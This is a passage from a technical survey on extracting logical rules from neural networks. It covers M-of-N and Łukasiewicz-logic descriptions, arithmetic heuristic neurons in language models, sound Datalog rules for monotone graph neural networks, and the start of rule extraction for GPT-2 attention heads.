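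The same neuron can be written in one line as the M-of-N rule "at least 5 of these 10". With twenty inputs and a threshold of ten, the DNF grows to 184,756 terms, while the M-of-N rule is still one line. Such rules can't express anything that DNF can't, but they are far more succinct. They are also closer to how the neuron works, since it adds up its inputs rather than checking for particular groups of five. The weights needn't be equal. A neuron with weights 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 and a threshold of 3.8 fires when at least two of its three inputs are on.

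M-of-N rules come from *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* by Towell and Shavlik (1993). They started with rules written by experts, built them into a network, trained the network on data, and extracted the corrected rules. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network and beat rules from methods that revise symbolic rules directly. Their earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, reports similar results on problems from molecular biology. These networks were unusually easy to describe because they began as rules and their neurons already had meanings.

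### Hidden neurons as atoms

In an ordinary trained network, neurons take many values and have no assigned meanings. NeuroLogic, the method of Geng and colleagues, turns neurons into atoms by choosing a cut-off for each. A cut-off's score is the fraction of a class's examples that reach it plus the fraction of other examples that fall below it, so a neuron that separates the class perfectly scores 2. For each class, the method keeps the highest-scoring neurons in one layer.

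Every training example of the class then gives a pattern of true and false atoms, and joining the distinct patterns with "or" gives a DNF formula. A decision tree shortens this formula. Finally, the method searches for a description of each atom in terms of the network's inputs. The resulting rules are propositional in this report's terms because their only variable stands for the whole input, although Geng and colleagues call them first-order.

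The table compares NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN, two earlier methods that extract rules layer by layer and substitute them into each other. It gives each method's fidelity, with the number of terms in brackets. XOR is an artificial task, the two MB datasets concern breast cancer patients, and MAGIC contains simulated telescope images of particle showers.

| Dataset | NeuroLogic | CGXPLAIN | ECLAIRE |
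|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 90.3% (10.8) | 92.4% (3.6) | 91.4% (87.0) |
| MB-ER | 92.7% (5.8) | 94.7% (5.9) | 94.7% (48.3) |
| MB-HIST | 92.0% (3.6) | 89.1% (5.2) | 89.4% (30.0) |
| MAGIC | 90.8% (6.0) | 91.5% (7.4) | 87.4% (392.2) |

NeuroLogic has about the same fidelity as the other two, but it is faster (17 seconds on MAGIC, against 45 and 240) and produces shorter terms, which average between 2.7 and 6.8 conditions. The MB-HIST figures are weak evidence, because 91.3 percent of those patients have the more common type of tumour. Always predicting that type would therefore be slightly more accurate than using the extracted rules, which were right 90.7 percent of the time.

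Geng and colleagues also applied the method to DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and about 66 million weights, already trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules over neurons in the last layer classified 80.58 percent of tweets correctly, and the network 80.59 percent. These figures don't establish high fidelity, because the rules and the network each misclassified about 19.4 percent of tweets, and if those were different tweets, the two could disagree on almost 39 percent.

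Accuracy also rose with every layer, starting at only 39 percent for rules over the first layer's neurons. By the last layer the network has completed most of its computation, so a short formula over those neurons describes only the final step. To describe the atoms, the researchers masked words and checked whether a term stopped being true. For sadness, this produced words such as "sad", "lost" and "nightmare". When used to detect sad tweets, these words had an F1 score of 0.499, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. The formula is accurate, but the words give only a rough idea of what its atoms mean.

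### Arithmetic by many simple conditions

Arithmetic is a better test of such descriptions because one can state conditions on numbers exactly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models combine many rules of thumb rather than following a general algorithm or memorizing answers.

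They began by replacing the output of one component at a time with its output on a different sum. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers from layer 16 on write the answer. To test whether these components suffice, they replaced the activations of all other components with their averages. The correct answer's score was 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the model with every component averaged and 1 is the intact model. They call this measure faithfulness, but it differs from internal faithfulness as used here because it shows that the circuit contains the right parts without showing that anyone has described their steps correctly.

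Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough for each operation. Many of them fire on a condition that a person can recognize. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a digit pattern, or two equal operands. It takes a few of these conditions together to determine the answer. For example, 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

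The network adds up the contributions of all these neurons, so the full description resembles a weighted M-of-N rule more than a DNF formula. A condition can fail without changing the answer if enough others hold.

An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one condition. It counted a match when the inputs that activate a neuron most overlapped by more than 60 percent with the inputs that meet the condition, so much of a matched neuron's activity could remain unexplained. The interventions are stronger evidence. Switching off all neurons matched to a given condition cut accuracy on sums that meet it by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and cut accuracy on other sums by less. Removing neurons matched to conditions relevant to a particular sum reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number matched to irrelevant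 conditions.

The account is less successful at explaining errors. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on sums that few of its conditions cover, but the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, although those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The researchers also acknowledge that they defined the types of condition themselves, so the categories may reflect what people find recognizable.

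*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on language-model arithmetic into an "algorithm" camp and a "heuristics" camp. One objection from the algorithm camp is that the neurons may be parts of a more orderly mechanism. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In their example, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578 while its units neurons are set to the values they had for 261 + 512 = 773. This changes only the last digit of the answer, giving 573.

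Across three models, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 7.5 to 68.5 percent of cases. The probability of the intended answer rose much more than that of other combinations of digits, so the separation is partial. The groups were also large, averaging 60 percent of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B. The main experiments left out sums that involve carrying, where treating each digit separately would fail.

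In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) make the more precise objection that a correct list of what each neuron responds to can still omit how the neurons work together. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month is six months after August. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead left it at 86 percent. Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum with a regular period, such as 2, 5 or 10, which fits the idea that it detects a remainder. But neurons with the same period produce the right output only jointly, by a form of trigonometry.

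Other tests give more support to the choice of neurons than to their labels. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats. When the largest model failed a problem in symbols but solved it in words or code, copying these neurons' values from the successful run corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the values of random neurons corrected almost none. However, any neurons that produce the answer would pass this test, regardless of how the answer is computed. Only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the labels usually overlapped.

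Even the choice of neurons depends partly on the method. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used a gradient-based technique that needs less compute and recovered 17 of Feucht's 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons.

### A logic with values between 0 and 1

All the descriptions so far turn a neuron's activation into true or false, which loses information. Consider the ReLU neuron $\max(0, x+y-1)$. When its inputs are 0 or 1, it computes "and" exactly, since it outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. At $x = 0.7$ and $y = 0.6$ it outputs 0.3, which rounds to false, but if we round the inputs first, both become 1 and the output is true. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, rounding the inputs and rounding the output give different answers 12.5 percent of the time. In all of these cases, "and" predicts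 true when the neuron's rounded output is false.

Łukasiewicz logic, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, avoids the rounding by allowing every truth value from 0 to 1. Its "or", "and" and "not" are

$$x \oplus y = \min(1, x+y), \qquad x \odot y = \max(0, x+y-1), \qquad \neg x = 1-x$$

The neuron above is $x \odot y$. These connectives agree with the ordinary ones on 0 and 1, but when a statement's value is strictly between 0 and 1, combining the statement with itself changes that value. For example, $0.3 \oplus 0.3 = 0.6$.

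By McNaughton's theorem, a function from $[0,1]^n$ to $[0,1]$ is the truth function of some formula in this logic if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with integer weights and biases whose outputs stay between 0 and 1 compute exactly these functions.

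Turning a formula into a network is easy. Each connective is a small ReLU network, for example $x \oplus y = 1 - \max(0, 1-x-y)$, and we can connect these networks in the order the connectives occur in the formula. Turning a network into a formula requires a three-step algorithm.

1. Replace ReLU by a function that also stops at 1. Write $\sigma(t) = \min(1, \max(0,t))$. Since the inputs are bounded, so is the sum $t$ that reaches each neuron. If $t$ never exceeds 2, then $\max(0,t) = \sigma(t) + \sigma(t-1)$. For example, 1.4 becomes 1 + 0.4. Larger bounds take more copies.
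2. Turn each clipped neuron into a formula by removing one unit of weight at a time. If $f$ is the neuron's weighted sum and $f_\circ$ is the same sum with the weight of $x_1$ reduced by 1, then
$$\sigma(f) = (\sigma(f_\circ) \oplus x_1) \odot \sigma(f_\circ + 1)$$
3. Substitute the formulas for one layer into the formulas for the next, until only the network's inputs remain.

Zhang and Bölcskei apply the second step to the neuron $\sigma(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$. Removing $x_1$ leaves $f_\circ = x_3 - x_2 - 1$, which is never positive, so $\sigma(f_\circ) = 0$ and the neuron equals $x_1 \odot \sigma(x_3 - x_2)$. Removing $x_3$ in the same way turns $\sigma(x_3 - x_2)$ into $x_3 \odot \neg x_2$. The neuron therefore equals $x_1 \odot x_3 \odot \neg x_2$, or "$x_1$ and $x_3$ and not $x_2$".

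A reader still can't treat such formulas as ordinary logic. A small network for the "hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0, has the formula

$$(x \oplus x) \odot \neg(x \odot x)$$

In Boolean logic, "x or x" and "x and x" both reduce to x, so this formula would reduce to the contradiction "x and not x". But the network outputs 1 at $x = ½$.

### How long the formulas get

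If $m$ is the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights, the algorithm's formula for that neuron contains at most $2^m - 1$ variable occurrences. The earlier "at least 5 of 10" neuron can be written as $\sigma(x_1 + \dots + x_{10} - 4)$, so its limit is 1,023. Applying the second step all the way through and dropping the parts that are always 0 or 1 gives 461 occurrences. The DNF and the conjunctive normal form each have 1,260. Łukasiewicz logic can add only through "and" and "or", so its formula is still much longer than the one-line M-of-N rule.

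The formula's length also depends on the network, not just the function. Composing $s$ copies of the hat function gives a sawtooth with $2^s$ linear pieces. The algorithm extracts a formula with $4^s$ mentions from a deep network that repeats the hat network $s$ times, or 256 for $s = 4$. It extracts a much longer formula from a network that computes the same sawtooth with a single hidden layer. That formula's length grows like $2^{2^{s+1}}$, which is about four billion for $s = 4$, up to a constant factor. The deep network reuses its intermediate results, and its formula has the same repeated structure.

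Before the final substitution, each neuron has its own formula, whose truth value equals the neuron's clipped activation on every input. The description is therefore faithful to the network's internal computation, as well as its outputs, almost by construction, which is rare among the methods considered here. The description can still be useless to a reader, because it restates what every neuron computes without explaining it.

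### When two networks compute the same function

The obvious remedy is to simplify the formula using the axioms of the logic. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that these axioms can turn the formula of one ReLU network into that of another, in finitely many steps, if and only if the two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1. The theorem excludes certain degenerate networks. It rests on Chang's older result that the axioms are complete, meaning that every equality that holds can be proved from them.

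One of their examples is a pair of networks that compute

$$\rho(1 - \rho(1-x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho(x) - \rho(x-1), \qquad \text{where } \rho(t) = \max(0,t)$$

The network on the left has two hidden layers and the one on the right has one. Reordering neurons or rescaling their weights can't convert one into the other, because neither operation changes the number of layers. The left network negates $x$ twice and the right one passes it through, so the axiom $\neg\neg x = x$ converts the formula for one into the formula for the other.

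Replacing $\neg\neg x$ with $x$ preserves the outputs but removes a step that the network performs. Any simplified formula may likewise describe the steps of a different network. Still, by the theorem, a derivation from one network's formula to another's proves that the two networks agree on every input in the unit cube, which sampling can't do because there are infinitely many inputs.

### Real weights, attention and longer inputs

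Trained networks don't have integer weights, which plain Łukasiewicz logic requires. Its connectives turn 0s and 1s into 0s and 1s, so no formula can match a network that halves its input. Extensions of the logic handle rational weights by adding an operation that divides a truth value by a whole number, and real weights by adding multiplication by a constant.

The neuron $\sigma(0.7x + 0.6y)$ illustrates the trade-off. The method for rational weights splits it into ten neurons with weights 7 and 6, takes a tenth of each, and adds them up. The general bound then allows up to $2^{13} - 1 = 8{,}191$ mentions of variables for each of the ten. The method for real weights gives $(0.7x) \oplus (0.6y)$, which is short because it keeps the original weights. But this formula explains little about the neuron, since $\oplus$ is just addition capped at 1.

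Heiman and colleagues obtain a similar correspondence using Rational Pavelka logic, which adds to Łukasiewicz logic a constant for every rational number between 0 and 1. Their networks have rational weights, and their activations may be any real numbers, so the translation rescales the interval $[-k, k]$ to $[0, 1]$. Up to this scaling, the logic and the networks are equally expressive. They argue that no such result holds for plain Łukasiewicz logic. Zhang and Bölcskei's theorem for the plain logic is consistent with this because it covers only integer weights and values between 0 and 1.

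Another approach is to train the network so that its weights become integers. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compared three ways of doing this on six small datasets. On MONK-3, a standard test problem, one produced the formula $\neg(\text{body shape} \oplus \text{jacket colour})$, which classified 97.2 percent of cases correctly. The most reliable method reached integer weights on every dataset, but none was best throughout. These methods build readable networks but do not help with a network that has already been trained.

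None of these theorems covers a whole transformer, because the exponentials in attention and the input-dependent rescaling in layer normalization are not piecewise linear. The feed-forward layers may not be either. As Feucht and colleagues describe, those in Llama-3.1-8B use a smooth function called SiLU in place of ReLU and multiply two weighted sums together. One could approximate all of these operations with linear pieces, but the formula would then no longer be exact, and one would have to measure its error.

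Propositional formulas also grow with the length of the input. The bracket rule takes one line in first-order logic, but in propositional logic it needs a separate clause for each position, listing all the earlier positions where the opening bracket could be. Counting repetitions, these clauses contain 5,050 atoms for strings of 100 symbols and 500,500 for strings of 1,000.

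## First-order rules extracted from graph neural networks

First-order rules avoid this growth because their variables range over every object in the input. The most developed results on extracting them concern graph neural networks, which people use to predict missing facts in a knowledge graph from the known ones. A knowledge graph is a set of facts, such as `Student(ann)` and `advises(bob, ann)`, and is usually incomplete.

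### From facts to facts

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, describe the most direct way to feed facts to such a network. Each object becomes a node, and each fact about two objects becomes an edge whose colour stands for the relation. A node's starting vector has one entry per label, which is 1 if the object has that label and 0 otherwise. Each layer then updates the vector $\mathbf{v}$ of every node:

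$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \sigma\Bigl(\mathbf{A}_\ell \mathbf{v}_{\ell-1} + \sum_{c} \mathbf{B}^c_\ell\, \text{agg}\{\mathbf{u}_{\ell-1} : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v \text{ by colour } c\} + \mathbf{b}_\ell\Bigr)$$

The matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ contain learned weights, $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, and "agg" takes the sum, maximum or mean of the neighbours' vectors. After the last layer, the network gives a node a label if the entry for that label in the node's vector reaches a threshold.

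Datalog suits these networks because a Datalog program also turns a set of facts into a set of facts, regardless of the graph's size or the objects' names. The single rule `P(x,y) → P(y,x)` makes P symmetric in every graph, whereas propositional logic needs a separate clause for each ordered pair of objects. However, the network corresponds to only one round of rule application. In a two-layer network, each node receives information from at most two steps away, so the network can't compute reachability.

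This encoding lets a network label nodes but not add edges. To predict edges, researchers either give pairs of objects their own nodes or add a scoring function that computes from two nodes' vectors whether a relation holds between them.

### Rules read off Neural-LP

Neural-LP, which Yang, Yang and Cohen introduced in 2017, is a neural model for the same task. It learns chain rules such as `R(x,y) and R(y,z) → T(x,z)`, and its weights give each rule a confidence. The model scores a possible fact by adding each rule's confidence once for every way the rule's conditions match the data, and predicts the fact if the total exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Its own extraction procedure prints every rule whose own confidence exceeds a second threshold $\gamma$.

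Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, proved that the printed rules can be both unsound and incomplete. Unsoundness arises when $\gamma$ is lower than $\beta$. For example, if a rule's confidence and $\beta$ are both 0.5, a single match doesn't exceed the threshold, so the model predicts nothing. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the procedure still prints the rule. Setting $\gamma$ to at least $\beta$ guarantees soundness, provided the weights and $\beta$ aren't negative.

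Incompleteness is harder to avoid. In their counterexample, the model has only the chain rule above, with confidence 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.75. Given `R(a,b)` and `R(b,d)`, the rule matches once, so the total is 0.5 and the model doesn't predict `T(a,d)`. Adding `R(a,c)` and `R(c,d)` creates a second path from a to d, which raises the total to 1, so the model predicts `T(a,d)`.

No plain Datalog program can match this behaviour. Suppose a program that doesn't mention c derives `T(a,d)` from all four facts. If we rename c to b, the four facts collapse into the first two. The derivation still works, because plain Datalog rules can't require two objects to be different. The program therefore derives `T(a,d)` from the first two facts alone, but the model doesn't. An inequality would solve the problem in this case. The rule `R(x,y) and R(y,z) and R(x,w) and R(w,z) and y ≠ w → T(x,z)` requires two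 different paths.

The team trained Neural-LP on 12 benchmarks based on the fact collections Freebase, NELL (gathered from web pages) and WordNet (relations between words). With $\gamma = \beta$, the rules often derived less than 3 percent of the model's predictions on Freebase and NELL, and typically 5 to 30 percent on WordNet. One reason is that a rule's confidence was a product of seven numbers, most below 0.5. Since $0.5^7$ is about 0.008, few rules could exceed a threshold of 0.01 alone, but many weak matches could exceed it together.

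The team fixed the problem by replacing every sum in the model with a maximum. A fact's score is then the highest confidence of any matching rule, so extra matches don't add to it. The team proved that when $\gamma = \beta$, the printed rules are sound and complete for this modified model.

The modified model was more accurate on nine of the 12 benchmarks, but on two of the WordNet benchmarks accuracy fell from 48 to 27 percent and from 46 to 17 percent. Neither version predicted well. Half the test facts were true, so guessing would get 50 percent right, and both versions scored below that on all four WordNet benchmarks. The experiment supports the claim that the repair lowers accuracy little on average, but only for a weak model.

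### Why soundness needs monotonicity

A rule is sound only if it holds on every possible set of facts, not just on a test set. Negative weights can easily make a rule unsound. For example, a one-layer network might add 1 for each P-neighbour of a node, subtract 1 for each Q-neighbour, and label the node A if the total is at least 1, which happens exactly when its P-neighbours outnumber its Q-neighbours.

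The rule `P(x,y) → A(x)` is unsound for this network. On a graph with the single fact `P(a,b)`, the total for `a` is 1, and both the network and the rule derive `A(a)`. If we add `Q(a,c)`, the total drops to 0 and the network no longer derives `A(a)`, but the rule still does. A longer rule that requires two different P-neighbours fails once there are two Q-neighbours. Any Datalog rule with conclusion A fails once we add enough Q-neighbours, so no such rule is sound for this network.

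The conflict arises because Datalog programs, like all Horn programs, are monotone. If a sound rule applies to a graph, it also applies to every graph that contains that graph, so the network must still make the same prediction.

We can instead keep the network and use a richer language. The rule "x has a P-neighbour and no Q-neighbour" is sound for A, but it doesn't cover a node with two P-neighbours and one Q-neighbour. Covering every case takes either an infinite list of rules of the form "at least $n+1$ P-neighbours and at most $n$ Q-neighbours", or a single rule that compares the two counts. First-order logic can't express that comparison when the counts are unbounded. Rules with counting would therefore describe the network exactly, but we would lose the simple derivations that make Datalog easy to use.

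### Networks without negative weights

The other option is to make the network monotone. If every entry of $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ is nonnegative and "agg" is a sum or maximum, a new fact can never lower a node's values. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved in 2023 that each such network with a suitable activation function, such as ReLU, is equivalent to one round of a Datalog program whose rules may contain inequalities, and that an algorithm can compute the program from the network. If the network uses only maxima, the program needs no inequalities.

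The result holds for sums, even though a node can have any number of neighbours and a rule has a fixed number of variables, because once a total reaches the threshold, more neighbours can't bring it back down. If each P-neighbour adds 0.5 and the threshold is 2, the network checks for at least four P-neighbours. A rule can express this with four variables and six inequalities, one for each pair of variables.

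Monotonicity also makes soundness easy to check. We turn the rule's conditions into a small graph with one object per variable, run the network on it, and check whether it predicts the conclusion. We repeat this for each way in which some of the variables could stand for the same object. For `P(x,y) and U(x) → Q(x,y)`, two runs are enough: one where x and y differ and one where they are the same. Any graph that satisfies the conditions contains one of these small graphs, and the additional facts can't remove the prediction. A few runs therefore determine whether the rule is sound for all of the infinitely many possible graphs, whereas Blum and colleagues could only sample inputs to BERT to look for counterexamples.

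The usual way to train a monotone network is to set every negative weight to zero after each training step. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) measures how this affects accuracy for all three kinds of aggregation. Each cell of the table gives the percentage accuracy of an unrestricted network, then that of a network without negative weights.

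| Dataset | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 51.2 → 93.2 | 51.8 → 92.0 | 75.2 → 93.4 |
| Freebase | 67.0 → 75.8 | 68.4 → 73.8 | 68.7 → 71.8 |
| WordNet | 93.6 → 95.5 | 93.9 → 94.9 | 93.7 → 95.5 |
| LUBM (simulated universities) | 95.7 → 91.6 | 96.1 → 91.0 | 97.1 → 91.5 |
| WordNet with exceptions | 86.9 → 69.5 | 89.5 → 66.9 | 86.2 → 71.6 |

The restriction improved accuracy on all three standard link-prediction benchmarks. Morris and Horrocks suggest that it prevents overfitting and that these datasets don't need negative weights. The jump on NELL may partly reflect how the researchers chose the threshold for predicting a fact. They chose it using a validation set, and in earlier work with the same encoding, the network could make predictions about only a few of the pairs in that set.

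The last row is for a version of WordNet to which the researchers had added facts using ordinary rules and rules with exceptions, of the form `R(x,y) and not S(y,z) → T(x,y)`. A monotone network can't withdraw `T(x,y)` when `S(y,z)` is added, and requiring monotonicity lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 points.

### Accurate networks with no sound rules

A network with negative weights may still be monotone for some labels. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, tested this for a version of R-GCN, a popular graph network, that sums over neighbours. They classified each entry of the output vector by tracing the signs of the weights that lead to it. If adding facts can never lower an entry, the check on tiny graphs still works for rules about the corresponding label.

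They call an entry unbounded if attaching enough new nodes to the graph can push its value down without limit. They prove that, for networks with ReLU, no Datalog rule about a label whose entry is unbounded is sound. The proof generalizes the trick with Q-neighbours. Given any graph that satisfies a rule's conditions, they attach a short chain of new nodes to the node in question, with $d$ copies of a suitable neighbour at the far end. As $d$ grows, the chain's negative contribution outweighs all the others, and the network no longer makes the prediction.

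The team trained R-GCN on the three standard benchmarks and on datasets with facts added by known rules. Every output entry of every unrestricted network was unbounded, so none of these networks had any sound rules, even where most of the correct answers followed from simple rules of the form `R(x,y) → S(x,y)`. On that version of WordNet, test accuracy was almost the same for the unrestricted network (99.66 percent) and a network without negative weights (99.67 percent), although 98 percent of the rules used to build the dataset were sound for the second network and none were sound for the first.

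A single graph is enough to make a rule unsound, and the graph in the proof may contain a node with an enormous number of artificial neighbours. A network could therefore follow a rule on every graph it is likely to receive in practice and still fail this test, so the result doesn't show that the unrestricted networks don't follow the rules in practice. The researchers list a relaxed definition of soundness as future work.

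They also tried a compromise, setting only the smallest weights to zero until a chosen share of the output entries became monotone. On WordNet with exceptions, the unrestricted network was 89 percent accurate and had no sound rules. Making just over half the entries monotone reduced accuracy to 70 percent and made 30 percent of the exception-free rules sound. Removing all negative weights reduced accuracy to 67 percent and made 52 percent of those rules sound.

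### Averages

Removing negative weights doesn't make a network with mean aggregation monotone, because adding a neighbour without a label lowers the average for that label. Morris and Horrocks give the example of a one-layer network, with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, that labels a node U if at least half its neighbours are labelled U. No first-order formula or Datalog program can define this property.

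Some rules can still be sound. Morris and Horrocks considered monotone rules built from "and", "or" and "has at least $n$ neighbours such that". They proved that if such a rule is sound for a mean network without negative weights, then so are very simple rules that cover all the same cases. These simpler rules can mention only the node's own labels and whether it has any neighbour of a given colour, but nothing else about that neighbour.

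The proof adds unlabelled neighbours until they dominate the average. Suppose the rule "x has three P-neighbours labelled B → A(x)" is sound, and a node has three such neighbours. As more unlabelled P-neighbours are added, the rule still applies, so the network must keep predicting A, but the average approaches what it would be with one unlabelled neighbour. If the network's score with one unlabelled neighbour were below the threshold, the node's score would also fall below it once enough were added, and the rule would be unsound. The network must therefore predict A for any node with a P-neighbour, labelled or not.

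For link prediction with nodes that represent pairs, this leaves only rules such as `R(x,y) and S(x,y) → T(x,y)`, where every condition uses the same pair in the same order, so symmetry rules are excluded. On a version of WordNet built with symmetry rules, mean networks without negative weights reached 100 percent accuracy but averaged only 0.4 sound rules each. In the 2024 experiment, all the symmetry rules were sound for the corresponding sum networks.

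Morris and Horrocks can still explain any single prediction with a sound rule. The rule describes everything within reach of the node and limits the number of neighbours of each colour, which prevents dilution. On LUBM these rules had 25 conditions on average. Using one of the simple rules wherever one sufficed reduced the average to 11, although one rule still had 1,914 conditions.

The simple rules also exposed mistakes that an accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Some networks had learned that everything is a publication, or that research assistants and graduate students are the same people. On Freebase, the networks had an average of 29 sound rules with no conditions, each stating that some relation holds between every pair the network considers.

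### Rules about pairs of objects

If each pair has its own node, the network can only predict links between objects that already appear together in some fact. Scoring functions remove this limit. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) proves that a monotone network with maximum aggregation and a monotone scoring function is again equivalent to a Datalog program. For sum aggregation, its theorem requires a scoring function of the form $\mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{M}_R\, \mathbf{t}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the two objects' vectors and the matrix $\mathbf{M}_R$ has no negative entries.

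The rules in these programs have separate conditions for x and y, with no shared variables, so they can't express many ordinary relationships correctly. For a network with maximum aggregation, `parent(x,z) and parent(z,y) → grandparent(x,y)` can be sound only if a more general rule without the shared z is also sound, such as `parent(x,z) and parent(w,y) → grandparent(x,y)`. Under that rule, anyone with a child is a grandparent of anyone with a parent. The scoring function receives one summary of x's surroundings and one of y's, so its score can't depend on whether both involve the same z. Neural-LP can express the grandparent rule because it follows paths from one object to the other.

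On Freebase, removing negative weights raised accuracy from 59 to 91 percent with one scoring function of this form. On versions of WordNet with added rules, removing them usually lowered accuracy by around 5 points. A model can have many sound rules and still predict poorly. When the scoring function was itself a small neural network, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules on NELL were sound. That model predicted nearly every candidate fact, so it found all the true ones, but only 52 percent of its predictions were correct.

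### Absence, and the reach of the guarantees

Plain Datalog can't express absence, counts or averages. With inequalities, it can express "at least four neighbours", but not "at most four" or "more than half". Negation makes it possible to express absence, and *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) uses it to characterize a broader family of networks with maximum aggregation. Soundness is then harder to check, because a network that makes a rule's prediction on a tiny graph satisfying the rule's conditions is no longer guaranteed to make it on larger graphs.

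All these guarantees concern a graph network's input and output facts, not the vectors in its hidden layers. The theorems also do not cover the internals of language models, which have negative weights and use attention instead of these fixed ways of combining neighbours.

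## Rules for attention heads in GPT-2 small

An attention head computes from the input how much weight each position gets, whereas a graph network combines neighbours in a fixed way. Rules for a head must therefore describe both which positions get weight and what they contribute. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted such rules from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

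### Sparse autoencoder features

The atoms of these rules are features. The vector at each position of GPT-2 small has 768 entries, and a single entry rarely means anything. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a vector as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, using only a few directions at a time:

$$\mathbf{x}_i \approx \sum_j f_j(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j(\mathbf{x}_i) \ge 0$ is its activation at position $i$. Training adjusts the directions to reconstruct the vectors accurately while keeping most activations at zero. Friedman and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the inputs to the heads, and trained a separate one with 2,048 features on the outputs of each head.

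People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. This method is subjective, and it can't reveal what switches a feature off, because it leaves out the texts where the feature is off.

### Attention scores and value scores

A head's output at position $t$ is the weighted average $\mathbf{y}_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti} W_V \mathbf{x}_i$. An output feature with direction $\mathbf{u}$ has the activation $\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{y}_t^\top \mathbf{u})$. If we replace each $\mathbf{x}_i$ with its sum of input features, the activation becomes

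$$\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti} \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\text{value}(k)\Bigr), \qquad \text{value}(k) = \mathbf{d}_k^\top W_V^\top \mathbf{u}$$

The same substitution in the attention weights gives

$$\alpha_{ti} \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{q,k} f_q(\mathbf{x}_t)\, f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\text{attn}(q,k)\Bigr), \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = \mathbf{d}_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K \mathbf{d}_k$$

The value score is how much feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score is how strongly feature $q$ at the current position makes the head attend to feature $k$ at another position. Both are computed directly from the weights, and the formulas are exact apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. But each head has about 600 million attention scores, one for every pair of input features, so a readable description must omit nearly all of them.

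### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

If $k$ has a positive value score and $q$ makes the head attend to $k$, the head implements a skip-gram rule, written `[k] … [q] → u`. Under this rule, the output feature $u$ is active if the current position holds $q$ and that position or an earlier one holds $k$. For example, one feature in the first layer is active on "then" in sentences that began with "If". Its top key feature stands for "If", with a value score of 0.139, and the matching query feature stands for "then", with an attention score of 0.132. As a first-order rule, a skip-gram is `q(x) and k(y) and y ≤ x → u(x)`, which Datalog can express.

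In an absence rule, written `[k'] … [q] ↛ u`, $k'$ suppresses the output feature. Another first-layer feature is active on "com" at the end of a web address, after "://", unless the address contains "twitter". Describing this feature requires negation, because adding "twitter" to the text removes a conclusion that held without it.

The token "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". It has a higher attention score with "com" than "://" has (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is only −0.007, against 0.119 for "://". If both features are equally active, "twitter" must get 17 times as much attention as "://" for their contributions to cancel, so its small negative value adds little to the suppression.

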